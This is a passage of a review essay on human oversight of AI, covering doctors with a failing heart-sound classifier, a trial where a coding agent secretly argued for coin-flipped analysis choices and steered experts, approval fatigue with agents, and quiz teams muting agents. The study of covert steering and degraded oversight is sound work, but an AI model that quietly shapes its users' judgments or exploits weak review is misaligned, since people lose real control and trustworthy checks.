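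How often she disagrees with the AI should worry her. If the AI is 96% accurate, she should expect to disagree with it on about 22% of recordings. If it is always wrong, she would disagree with it every time she was right, or on 80% of recordings. But to notice this she would have to keep a tally over many cases, which the task did not require. The 24 people who judged first had all the information needed for such a tally, but only three of them mentioned the decline unprompted.

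### When judging first helps

Cognitive forcing has done better in some studies outside cardiology and failed in others. In an early test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), it reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, but the benefit went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking (a high "need for cognition"). According to the literature summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forms of cognitive forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent.

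The best recent evidence for making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice comes from trainee teachers. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Dong Yan (2026) gave them classroom scenarios and asked them to choose a teaching plan and a rationale for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was that the pupil's silence showed a lack of engagement and that the teacher should call on pupils at random. When the advice was misleading, trainees who had judged first chose the expert panel's preferred plan and rationale 53.5% of the time, against 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. They also copied the bad advice in full less often (26% against 47%). When the advice was good, the order made no significant difference.

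Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice helped the trainee teachers but not the physicians. The two tasks differ in several ways that might explain this, and no experiment has separated them. The trainees had to pick a reason as well as an answer, so they had an argument to compare with the advice. A participant who has classified a heart sound as normal may have only an impression to weigh against the AI's "abnormal". Unlike the physicians, the trainees also hadn't just read that the AI was 96% accurate. If these differences matter, making people commit to an answer first will help most when they can give reasons for it.

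### Learning from results

Schlicker's participants never found out which answers were right. Experiments with other physicians suggest that whether feedback would have helped these participants quickly notice the classifier was failing depends on the kind of feedback.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the rest as not very sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

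The physicians nonetheless gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians' own treatment decisions helped hide the mistake. At those treatment rates, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only 14 of the other 30. The second group did worse because fewer of them got the drug, but the difference makes the label appear to predict recovery. To detect the mistake, a physician had to leave out the untreated patients and compare the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often.

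In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the "less sensitive" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 for the two groups when the correct rating was zero. This error is harder to excuse because they left most of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, about 19 out of 30, and could see them recover as often as the treated ones.

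Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some deference was reasonable. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors had no prior knowledge of the disease and no information about whether anyone had validated the AI. That could justify their first few treatment decisions, but it does much less to justify their final ratings of what the drug had done for the patients they had just treated.

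People learn faster when feedback clearly shows that the advice was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without the answers, they relied on the always-right chatbot 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time. Even with clear feedback, people often followed bad advice when they were unsure of their own answer. In one experiment with feedback, 61% of participants adopted the always-wrong chatbot's answer on a final question after it had misled them on four others. The researchers had picked that question because the participant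 had little confidence in their own answer to it.

A cardiologist may get clear feedback on the classifier's result when an ultrasound scan follows it. But if the result is "normal", there may be no scan, and a missed murmur will look like a correct reading until the patient falls ill.

### Whether explanations help

If people can't learn from outcomes, an explanation might let them judge each recommendation on its merits. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task from scratch. That condition explains much of the otherwise conflicting evidence.

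In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared explanations on two tasks among university students. They chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. They measured error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants replaced with the right one.

The first task used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. People who saw a written explanation from a language model recovered from 16% of the AI's errors, and people who saw the probability it assigned to each option recovered from 37.5%. The differences between the types of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), with only 20 people in each group, so this is not strong evidence against explanations. None of the additions significantly improved overall accuracy over showing the AI's answer alone.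 In a smaller study with the same kind of puzzle, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

The second task used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Here the explanations helped, and the differences in error recovery were significant. People who read the model's reasoning recovered from 47.5% of its errors, still less than half, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answer. They scored 72.5% overall and were the only group to beat the AI's 60%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem because readers can check it line by line against the question, whereas they have to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. This remains a guess, because the two tasks also used different AI models.

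Results from doctors are similarly mixed. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI. This may be partly because the model itself got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step, against 75% when it gave only an answer. On cases where the format did not affect whether the model was right, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses adopted the top one in 63% to 80% of cases when it was wrong, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a single wrong answer with no explanation.

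Citations have a similar weakness. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians an assistant that cited its sources, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In some cases, however, a physician started with the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 of these cases when they judged that no citation supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. Some may have seen support because they were already wavering. Still, reading a source is easier than making a diagnosis, and a wrong answer can also pass that check easily.

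How much people like an explanation is a poor guide to its value. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 22 clinicians explanations in four layouts. Average trust ranged from 3.0 out of 5 for a table to 4.2 for text with highlighted passages, but accuracy did not differ significantly between layouts. It was above 95% in all four, which left little room for improvement.

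### Two standards of success

Schlicker and colleagues argue that anyone who relies on human oversight should first decide what would count as success. They propose two possible standards: the human and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the human alone. In their experiment, participants working with the AI did no better than the AI alone in the first block, and did worse than unaided people in the other three.

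The right standard depends on why the physician is involved. Beating the AI becomes easier as the AI gets worse, and in the last block random guessing would have done it. A hospital that keeps physicians involved as a safety net against malfunctions therefore needs to compare physicians using the AI with unaided physicians, to learn whether patients are worse off than if it had never bought the system. If the AI is working well and the hospital wants to know whether a physician's review is worth the time, it should check whether the review improves on the AI alone. In either case, the hospital may lack the measurements it needs. Physicians' unaided performance may also decline over the years as they lose practice, although Schlicker and colleagues note that making people judge first could help preserve their skills.

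Schlicker and colleagues conclude that physicians should not be the only safeguard. The system could display how uncertain each classification is, and hospitals and developers could share accountability and monitor performance across large numbers of patients. They suggest tools that track shifts in how common a condition appears to be or in the mix of patient groups.

Their own last block shows how such a tool could fail. The AI called all five normal recordings abnormal and all five abnormal ones normal, so it flagged half of them, which was the true proportion. A monitor that counted only the abnormal results would not have detected the errors.

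A hospital would do better to compare the AI's outputs with judgments that people made without seeing them. For a physician who is right 80% of the time, disagreement with the AI would have risen from about 26% of recordings in the first block to 80% in the last. Comparing the AI's outputs with people's final answers would miss much of that rise, because people adopt the AI's mistakes. Cognitive forcing did not improve participants' accuracy, but it would provide the independent first answers needed for the comparison. A hospital could collect these answers for a sample of recordings and assign someone to compare them with the AI's, with the authority to switch it off.

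## Analysts working with an AI agent that leaned one way

Every recording in the heart-sound experiment was either normal or abnormal, so the researchers could count the recommendations that physicians should have rejected. But many expert decisions have no single right answer. A statistician who estimates the effect of a programme has to choose what to measure and whom to compare, and competent colleagues may choose differently. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) points out that people usually assume experts still make these choices when they hand work to an AI agent.

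In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested that assumption in a randomised trial. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that studies cause and effect, to analyse a dataset with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Participants did not know that a coin flip had decided which option the agent would favour at each important choice.

### An advisory service for farmers

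Each participant played the lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. The board would consider the service worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). But another Chinese outlet, 新智元, reported in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026) that the board had not defined productivity.

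The analysts therefore had to choose a measure. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Stephen Turner, 2026) lists the two options as crop yield per hectare and yield per unit of operating cost. Suppose that farms with an adviser harvest 6% more per hectare but spend 5% more on fertiliser and labour. The service then easily meets the board's threshold on yield per hectare but fails on yield per unit of cost, which has risen by less than 1%. Data on farms can't show which measure the board should use, because a cooperative that is short of land might reasonably care about the first, while one whose members are struggling with costs might care about the second.

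The other three analytical decisions were similar:

- *Method.* Analysts could use difference-in-differences, which compares how enrolled and other farms changed over time and assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Or they could compare the two groups' productivity directly and adjust for known differences between them, which assumes that no important difference is missing from the data.
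- *Scope.* They could estimate the effect on the farms that had enrolled or on the full membership.
- *Weighting.* They could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more.

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

The coin flips covered these four decisions and the final recommendation. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for its assigned option, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

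### What the analysts chose

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip would have matched their choices about half the time. The agent's support for an option raised the chance that a participant would pick it by 72 percentage points, from about 14% to 86%. The same figures would result if participants had let the agent settle 72% of the decisions and made the other 28% on their own, agreeing with the agent by chance on half of those.

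KIberblick reports that on 77% of the decisions, the agent named its side before the participant had taken one. When a participant had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched, 53 points more than the roughly 7% who switched when the agent agreed.

Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how much the agent influenced people. With 50 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate difference between novices and veterans. Still, The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid.

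The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its lean moved recommendations by an estimated 17 points, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Herdağdelen and colleagues had also registered a prediction about people who recommend a policy that conflicts with their own estimate, such as extending the service after estimating that it falls short of the threshold. There the agent's lean had an estimated effect of 23 points, also not significant (p = 0.110).

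The recommendations were not independent of the agent, because participants made them after seeing an estimate that the earlier choices had strongly influenced. An agent with no view about the advisory service could therefore affect whether it was extended or discontinued by arguing for yield per hectare. The leans on the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, and with so few participants the difference amounts to roughly ten recommendations.

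### Why "overreliance" does not fit

Research on reliance usually counts how often people accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that this count requires a correct answer to compare against. The arithmetic in the benefits office example requires one too. Here both options were defensible, so a reviewer could find no mistake even if an analyst followed the agent every time.

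The analysts were also much better equipped than the clerk. They had passed a test of causal inference, they could use either option, and nobody penalised them for disagreeing. Their work with the agent would count as involved interaction in Chiodo and colleagues' scheme, since their answers could redirect the analysis at several points. Although they had what they needed to evaluate and override the agent, a coin toss still settled most of the analysis.

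Even if both options are acceptable, this matters to a client who hires an analyst for her judgment. It can matter that a particular person makes the choice, as in Kozlovski's example of the two careers. The cooperative's board might want that person to be someone who has thought about what its members need.

The larger worry is many analysts using the same agent. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. If ten analysts work separately and get different answers, their client learns that the result depends on the method. If they all follow the same agent, they may agree, and the client could mistake this for confirmation. In presenting a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic raises a related concern that the distinctive choices of AI systems could shape how whole fields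 understand society.

An agent's usual choice may also have little to do with the question. The British innovation charity Nesta asked an agent to estimate the effects of features in a survey. The agent reported effects for individuals on every run in the programming language R, but effects for the population when it worked in Python. Nesta attributes the difference to the most popular software libraries in each language. Framing can also affect an agent's conclusions. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents received identical numbers with different descriptions of the subject. In all three domains tested, they reached affirmative conclusions most often when the description fitted the model's existing beliefs.

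### Persuasion or deference

One could read the trial as showing that people respond sensibly to good arguments. Most participants knew little about farming and may have had no view on the best measure of productivity. The agent gave an honest reason for a defensible option, and they accepted it. When justifying their choices afterwards, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, as one would expect if they found them convincing. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, but people explaining a decision normally give their reasons without saying who suggested them.

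A less flattering interpretation is that participants accepted the first option presented with a plausible argument. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the alternative, and participants often did not ask. On 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about other options. That looks like deference, although they may have weighed the argument without saying so.

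The coin flips show that the agent's side shifted participants' choices, but not how, because the agent always gave its preference and its arguments together. An experiment could separate the two by giving some analysts only the agent's preference, without reasons, and others the best case for both options followed by the same preference. If analysts followed the preference without reasons almost as often, the arguments would have mattered little. If they followed the agent much less after hearing both cases, that would suggest they had listened to the arguments but had heard only one side.

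It is also unclear how much participants noticed. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, yet 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Nobody suspected that the agent had an assigned position, and those who followed the agent on every decision were as confident as everyone else. However, the ownership rating covered only the recommendation, on which the agent had no significant direct effect. Participants may have been right that they made the recommendation themselves, but may have overlooked how much the earlier steps had determined it.

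Experts can miss this kind of influence. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it. A listing price contains no argument about the house, so honest persuasion is a less likely explanation for the agents than for the analysts.

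Either reading is a problem for an organisation that wants an independent check. A manager who requires an analyst's signature may assume that the analyst examined the question separately from the agent. If the agent supplied both the choice and the reasons for it, the signature is not evidence of a separate examination, even if the analyst sincerely agrees.

### How far the result generalises

Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan, which limits researchers' freedom to pick a favourable analysis after seeing the results. But they registered it only after the first 17 participants had started. This matters less for an effect of 72 points than for results near the threshold of significance.

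The analysts' agent had instructions to take a side, whereas an ordinary agent may present a choice more neutrally or change its position more easily when someone pushes back. The participants did only one task, with synthetic data, and they knew the methods but not the field. According to 新智元, 65% of them had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, but KIberblick notes that just under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. An agricultural economist might have had firm opinions about how to measure productivity, and an analyst at a real cooperative could ask the board what it meant by "productivity".

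Eleven further recruits in the trial chose to work without the agent. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, which would be six out of 11 and three out of 50. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. Because people chose whether to use the agent, the two groups may have differed in skill or motivation, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap the agent caused. It probably caused some of it, though. If so, a client might get a more competent analysis from an analyst who used the agent, even though that analyst made fewer of the choices in it.

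### Agents that ask permission

The analysts could reconsider a statistical method before submitting their reports. An agent that deletes files or makes a payment may give its user no such chance, so many agents ask for approval before certain actions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this arrangement wears down the users who must give approval.

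The user of an agent has to get something done while supervising the system doing it. Supervision means following plans, reasoning traces and software commands that appear faster than anyone can read them. Requests for approval interrupt the user's work, and after enough of them users stop paying attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". But when an agent asks less often, the user has more to review each time. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), a study of the company's own staff, found that Claude Code generally completed about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier.

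Mitchell and colleagues do not report how often users approve agents' requests, and a high approval rate would not prove inattention. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful user approves those 97 and blocks the three harmful ones, while a user who clicks "yes" without reading approves all 100. Their approval rates differ by only three percentage points.

Mitchell and colleagues' second concern is that people lose the skills they need for oversight. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator practises less and is less prepared for the rare emergency in which the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues think this is already happening with AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer".

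The evidence they cite for this is suggestive but uneven. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call this initial evidence, and writing essays differs considerably from supervising an agent. Another study found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People might take these shortcuts without having lost any ability. Several of the other sources are developers' own accounts of boredom and failing attention. Similarly, some of the 53 employees interviewed in Anthropic's study worried about losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code, but the study did not test whether they had lost them.

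Fatigue is different from loss of skill, because a tired reviewer may recover after a break, while one who has forgotten how to do the work needs practice. A junior employee who has always used an agent may never have learned the work. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research* raises this risk for the training of scientists. A study could follow agent supervisors for many months and regularly measure how many planted errors they catch, both when rested and at the end of a shift. Without such evidence, the claim that overseeing agents destroys the ability to oversee them remains a plausible hypothesis.

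Mitchell and colleagues also describe how weak oversight could make agents worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that a system has done well. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed plans, training on those approvals would produce more such plans and make careful review even rarer. Developers could cause this unintentionally by rewarding approval as a substitute for correct work.

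Sceptics may reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for someone to read, while an agent takes actions that someone must approve. That difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better tools and clearer records will solve the problem, but say that somebody still has to read the records and that better software will not reduce reviewers' working hours.

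### Proposed remedies

The simplest suggestion is for analysts to write down their own view before they consult the agent. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which had mixed results in the experiments with physicians and teachers. The Greenfields trial gives modest reason for hope. Among participants who had taken a side before the agent disagreed, 40% kept it, whereas participants as a whole went against the agent on 14% of decisions. But those who took a side early may have had stronger opinions, so asking everyone to write down a view first might help less.

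Agents could also ask for the user's view first, or present the strongest case for each option. Turner thinks users can already get much of this by giving a coding agent standing instructions to point out each judgment call and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. This would address the agent's one-sidedness in the trial, but it would do less for a user who reads both cases and then asks the agent which one to pick.

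For AI agents that take actions, Mitchell and colleagues propose fewer and better requests for approval. An organisation can define in advance what the agent may do alone, leave mechanical checks to software, and have a person review related actions as one batch. To distinguish attentive reviewers from those who approve everything, it can plant known errors and count how many each person catches. This is also a form of workplace surveillance, and employees might learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones. People would regularly do the underlying work without AI to preserve their skills. To limit fatigue, they would take regular breaks, rotate between tasks, and split long shifts among several people.

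These measures take time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. KIberblick reports that the Greenfields researchers propose a more selective approach, in which teams decide which choices need a person's own judgment and set aside time for those.

The Greenfields analysis involves four decisions with two options each, and a coding agent could quickly run all 16 combinations. If the service cleared the threshold in 15 of them, the analyst's choices would hardly matter. If it cleared the threshold in eight, the analyst could show board members which choices changed the answer and ask what they meant by productivity.

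## Quiz experts and doctors working with AI partners

Trivia questions have right answers, unlike the choices in the Greenfields analysis, so researchers can use a quiz to measure how often people trust an AI that is wrong and ignore one that is right. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced quiz players, in nine teams, played 24 matches with AI agents as teammates. Entrants in an open competition had built the 16 agents from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Players knew the agents only by nicknames, and each team drafted two at a time.

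The matches alternated between two kinds of question. In a *tossup*, a moderator read out clues that went from hard to easy, and any human or agent could buzz in at any point. A right answer earned ten points and a bonus question, while a wrong one shut the team out of that tossup and could cost five points. Agents buzzed without human approval, and a team could stop an agent only by muting it between questions, which silenced it for the rest of the match. In a *bonus*, which had three parts, the human players first agreed on an answer. They then saw an answer from each of their two agents, with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave the team's final answer.

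### Muting a teammate

The tossups were a form of delegation, since players could not see an agent's answer before it counted. The first clue of one question described a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, and an agent buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's team immediately asked to mute it.

In the study by Gor and colleagues, teams muted an agent about 150 times. The study's count of 387 delegation decisions is higher because it covers every recorded tossup response. An agent's recent accuracy best predicted whether its team would mute it, and teams also muted agents more often on topics where agents did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning.

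The researchers estimate that muting earned eight of the nine teams more points than leaving their agents active would have. Together, the teams got 79% of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how every agent would perform. But they chose the best moment to mute only 9% of the time and were late 73% of the time, when the agent might already have lost them points. These figures are estimates because nobody can know whether a human would have got the question right if the agent had not answered.

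Players who muted an agent overrode it without evaluating any particular answer. They only needed to know how often it was right, which the game showed them after every question.

### Accepting an answer they could see

In the 1,440 bonus decisions, the players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent's were right 59.4% of the time. With perfect foresight, picking the better of a team's two agents on every question would have scored 77.6%. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. At least one of the first answers was right in only 81.2% of cases, so teams sometimes found a correct answer that neither the players nor their agents had given at first.

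That is a clear gain from working together, but the questions favoured collaboration because their writers had designed them so that humans and AI systems would struggle with different things. Individual agents also ranged from 30% to 80% accuracy, so a team that always had the best agent and copied its answers might have come close to 81.7%.

When the players were wrong and an agent's output contained the right answer, they stuck with their own answer 3.9% of the time. When they were right, they switched to an agent's wrong answer 1.7% of the time. Neither of these rates, of missed and misplaced reliance, counts cases where the players swapped their own wrong answer for an agent's wrong answer. Both rates are low partly because in half of all cases the players had no answer or weren't confident in theirs, and then they almost always took an agent's. When they were confident but wrong, they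 missed the agent's right answer 16.9% of the time. If one agent repeated their mistake while the other had the right answer, they kept the mistake in 20 of 31 cases.

When players changed their answers, they mostly relied on agreement between the two agents (about 55% of decisions) or their own knowledge of the subject (about a third). The analysis left out cases where every available answer was wrong. In the remaining cases, decisions based on the agents' agreement were always right, those based on players' own knowledge were right about 90% of the time, and the few based on confidence scores were right about half the time.

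Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers. But players also tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks, even though quotation marks were only a weak sign that the answer was right. Over the rounds, players got better at picking the right agent when the two disagreed, especially on hard questions. Unlike the physicians in the heart-sound experiment, the players found out how their choices turned out.

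### A second opinion for doctors

Doctors rarely get such quick feedback, so they may depend more on comparing their reasoning with the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) built that comparison into a version of GPT-4 through special instructions. They asked 70 American physicians to work through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, the doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had produced them.

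The trial randomly assigned groups of doctors to one of two procedures:

- *AI first.* The doctor entered the case and read the AI's five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering.
- *AI second.* The doctor answered with the help of ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then entered the case and the answer together. After reading the AI's analysis, the doctor kept or revised the answer.

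The system could then combine the two views in a table that listed every candidate diagnosis, showed whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed it, and gave a short critique of each. Doctors in the AI-second group saw the table automatically, and the others could ask for it. Both groups could then discuss the case with the AI.

Doctors in the AI-second group averaged 75% on their first answers, using ordinary resources alone, and 82% with the AI's help. The AI-first group averaged 85%. The AI alone averaged 87% according to the paper's results section, but 90% according to its abstract. The doctors' gains over the 75% baseline were statistically significant, but the differences between the two procedures and between the assisted doctors and the AI alone were not.

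The AI-first group scored significantly higher than the AI-second group, by 8.9 percentage points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that would most affect a patient. This is further evidence that making doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's does not reliably help. Seeing the AI's analysis also lowered the score for these decisions in 8% of the AI-second group's cases.

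The doctors' diagnoses also influenced the AI, even though it had been instructed to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, but only 3% of the time when it hadn't. Some of the overlap therefore came from the AI repeating the doctor's opinion, which the doctor could have mistaken for confirmation.

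Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the collaborative design, because an earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. But no doctors in their trial used the AI without the special instructions, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the design. The earlier trial also had more participants who were using generative AI for the first time, 32% compared with 8% in this one.

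### The average across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

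The second figure was positive when humans were better than the AI (g = 0.46), meaning the combination beat both, and negative when the AI was better (g = −0.54), meaning the combination did worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In the same experiment, on bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

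The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) but gained when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain alone was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was.

The doctors' trial roughly fits this pattern, because the AI was stronger and the assisted doctors scored between their unaided level and the AI's. The quiz teams are an exception because they beat stronger partners, possibly because recognising a right answer is easier than recalling it. A player who could not name a composer might still know which of two suggestions was wrong. The players also had two agents to compare, whereas each doctor had one.

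Later research has mostly confirmed the average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find studies of generative AI and extract 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Combinations did better than humans alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that included the AI's own performance, they again did worse than the better partner (g = −0.35). This estimate is lower than the 2024 estimate, but the margins of error overlap. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

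The evidence on how to organise the work has changed. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect from explanations or from dividing a task between human and AI, although only three of its experiments assigned separate parts in advance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better by both measures, and those with explanations showed larger gains over humans alone. These are correlations, and studies that divide the work may differ in other ways. Newer models also outperform those used in the quiz and the doctors' trial, so people may have less to add.

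### Should people override an AI that is better than they are?

These averages support a serious objection to insisting on human override. If an AI is clearly more accurate than the person checking it, that person's overrides will on average add mistakes, which may harm someone else. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which people who saw the verdicts of a model with 90% accuracy reached only 76%. For every 100 statements, they overturned 14 more correct verdicts than incorrect ones, so fewer than half of their overrides improved the result.

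There is also a theoretical obstacle. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules for turning two parties' probability estimates into a yes-or-no decision. Even if both sets of estimates are well calibrated, any rule that doesn't essentially always defer to the same party will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two. Combining the estimates safely requires knowing more about when each party is wrong. The theorem still allows one party to correct only the other's obvious errors, but high confidence is not enough to make an error obvious.

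Defenders of override can reply that average accuracy hides rare errors with terrible consequences. Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, discuss Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and pilots with little recent practice at flying by hand stalled a plane they could still have saved. The case shows why rare failures matter, but it is poor evidence that a human backup will handle them. Autor and Manyika conclude that human backups need to stay in practice. They prefer tools like the head-up display, which shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight while the pilot keeps flying. They report that airlines have found fewer tail strikes and tyre blowouts when pilots land with this display than when an automatic system lands the plane.

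Conditions may also change so that an AI loses its advantage. The quiz shows that people can respond to this when results come quickly, though they usually respond late. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment, who had no such feedback, did not notice when the AI malfunctioned completely. This reply is therefore a stronger argument for monitoring an AI's results and giving someone the power to switch it off than for having a person review each case.

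The best-supported reply is that people sometimes know things the AI doesn't. A radiologist may know a patient's history, for example, and a judge may see something in court that is missing from the file. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. But extra information does not guarantee better overrides. The review also cites research in which judges departed from algorithmic sentencing advice differently depending on the defendant's race, and Black defendants received longer sentences. An employer who wants to justify overrides on the grounds that reviewers know more should check whether the overrides are usually right, and which reviewers usually get them right.

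Some reasons for human control have nothing to do with accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, and a society might reasonably want a person to make certain decisions even if that leads to more mistakes. Researchers cannot refute that position with experiments, but they can estimate how many mistakes human control adds, which was 14 wrong verdicts per 100 in the lie-detection task. The person must also have a real say in the decision, since otherwise the public bears the extra mistakes without getting the human control that was meant to justify them.

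### Finding the point of disagreement

Autor and Manyika think many tools give people too little to work with. Their example is CheXpert, an AI tool that reads X-rays but could not use patients' histories. In an experiment at MIT, it outperformed two thirds of the radiologists, yet giving the radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. (Autor and Manyika write that accuracy declined, but in the sentence they quote, the researchers say only that it did not rise.) The radiologists often overrode the tool when it was confident and deferred to it when it was uncertain.

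A radiologist who disagreed with CheXpert could only accept or ignore its diagnosis, whereas two clinicians who disagree can talk until they find out why. One may have overlooked a symptom, or they may arrive at a diagnosis that neither had considered. In Autor and Manyika's view, a tool designed to do the whole job that falls short will also be a poor collaborator, because it was built to replace the expert's judgment and cannot respond to it.

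In one such exchange in the doctors' trial, the AI wrote that a patient had a fever, and a doctor objected that the case description did not mention one. The patient's temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F, and the AI corrected itself. If the AI had given only its verdict, the doctor would not have known that it had misread the temperature. But it is unclear how much conversation contributed to the trial's overall result. A third of the doctors in the AI-second group entered only the required input, yet all of these doctors changed some answers after reading the AI's analysis.

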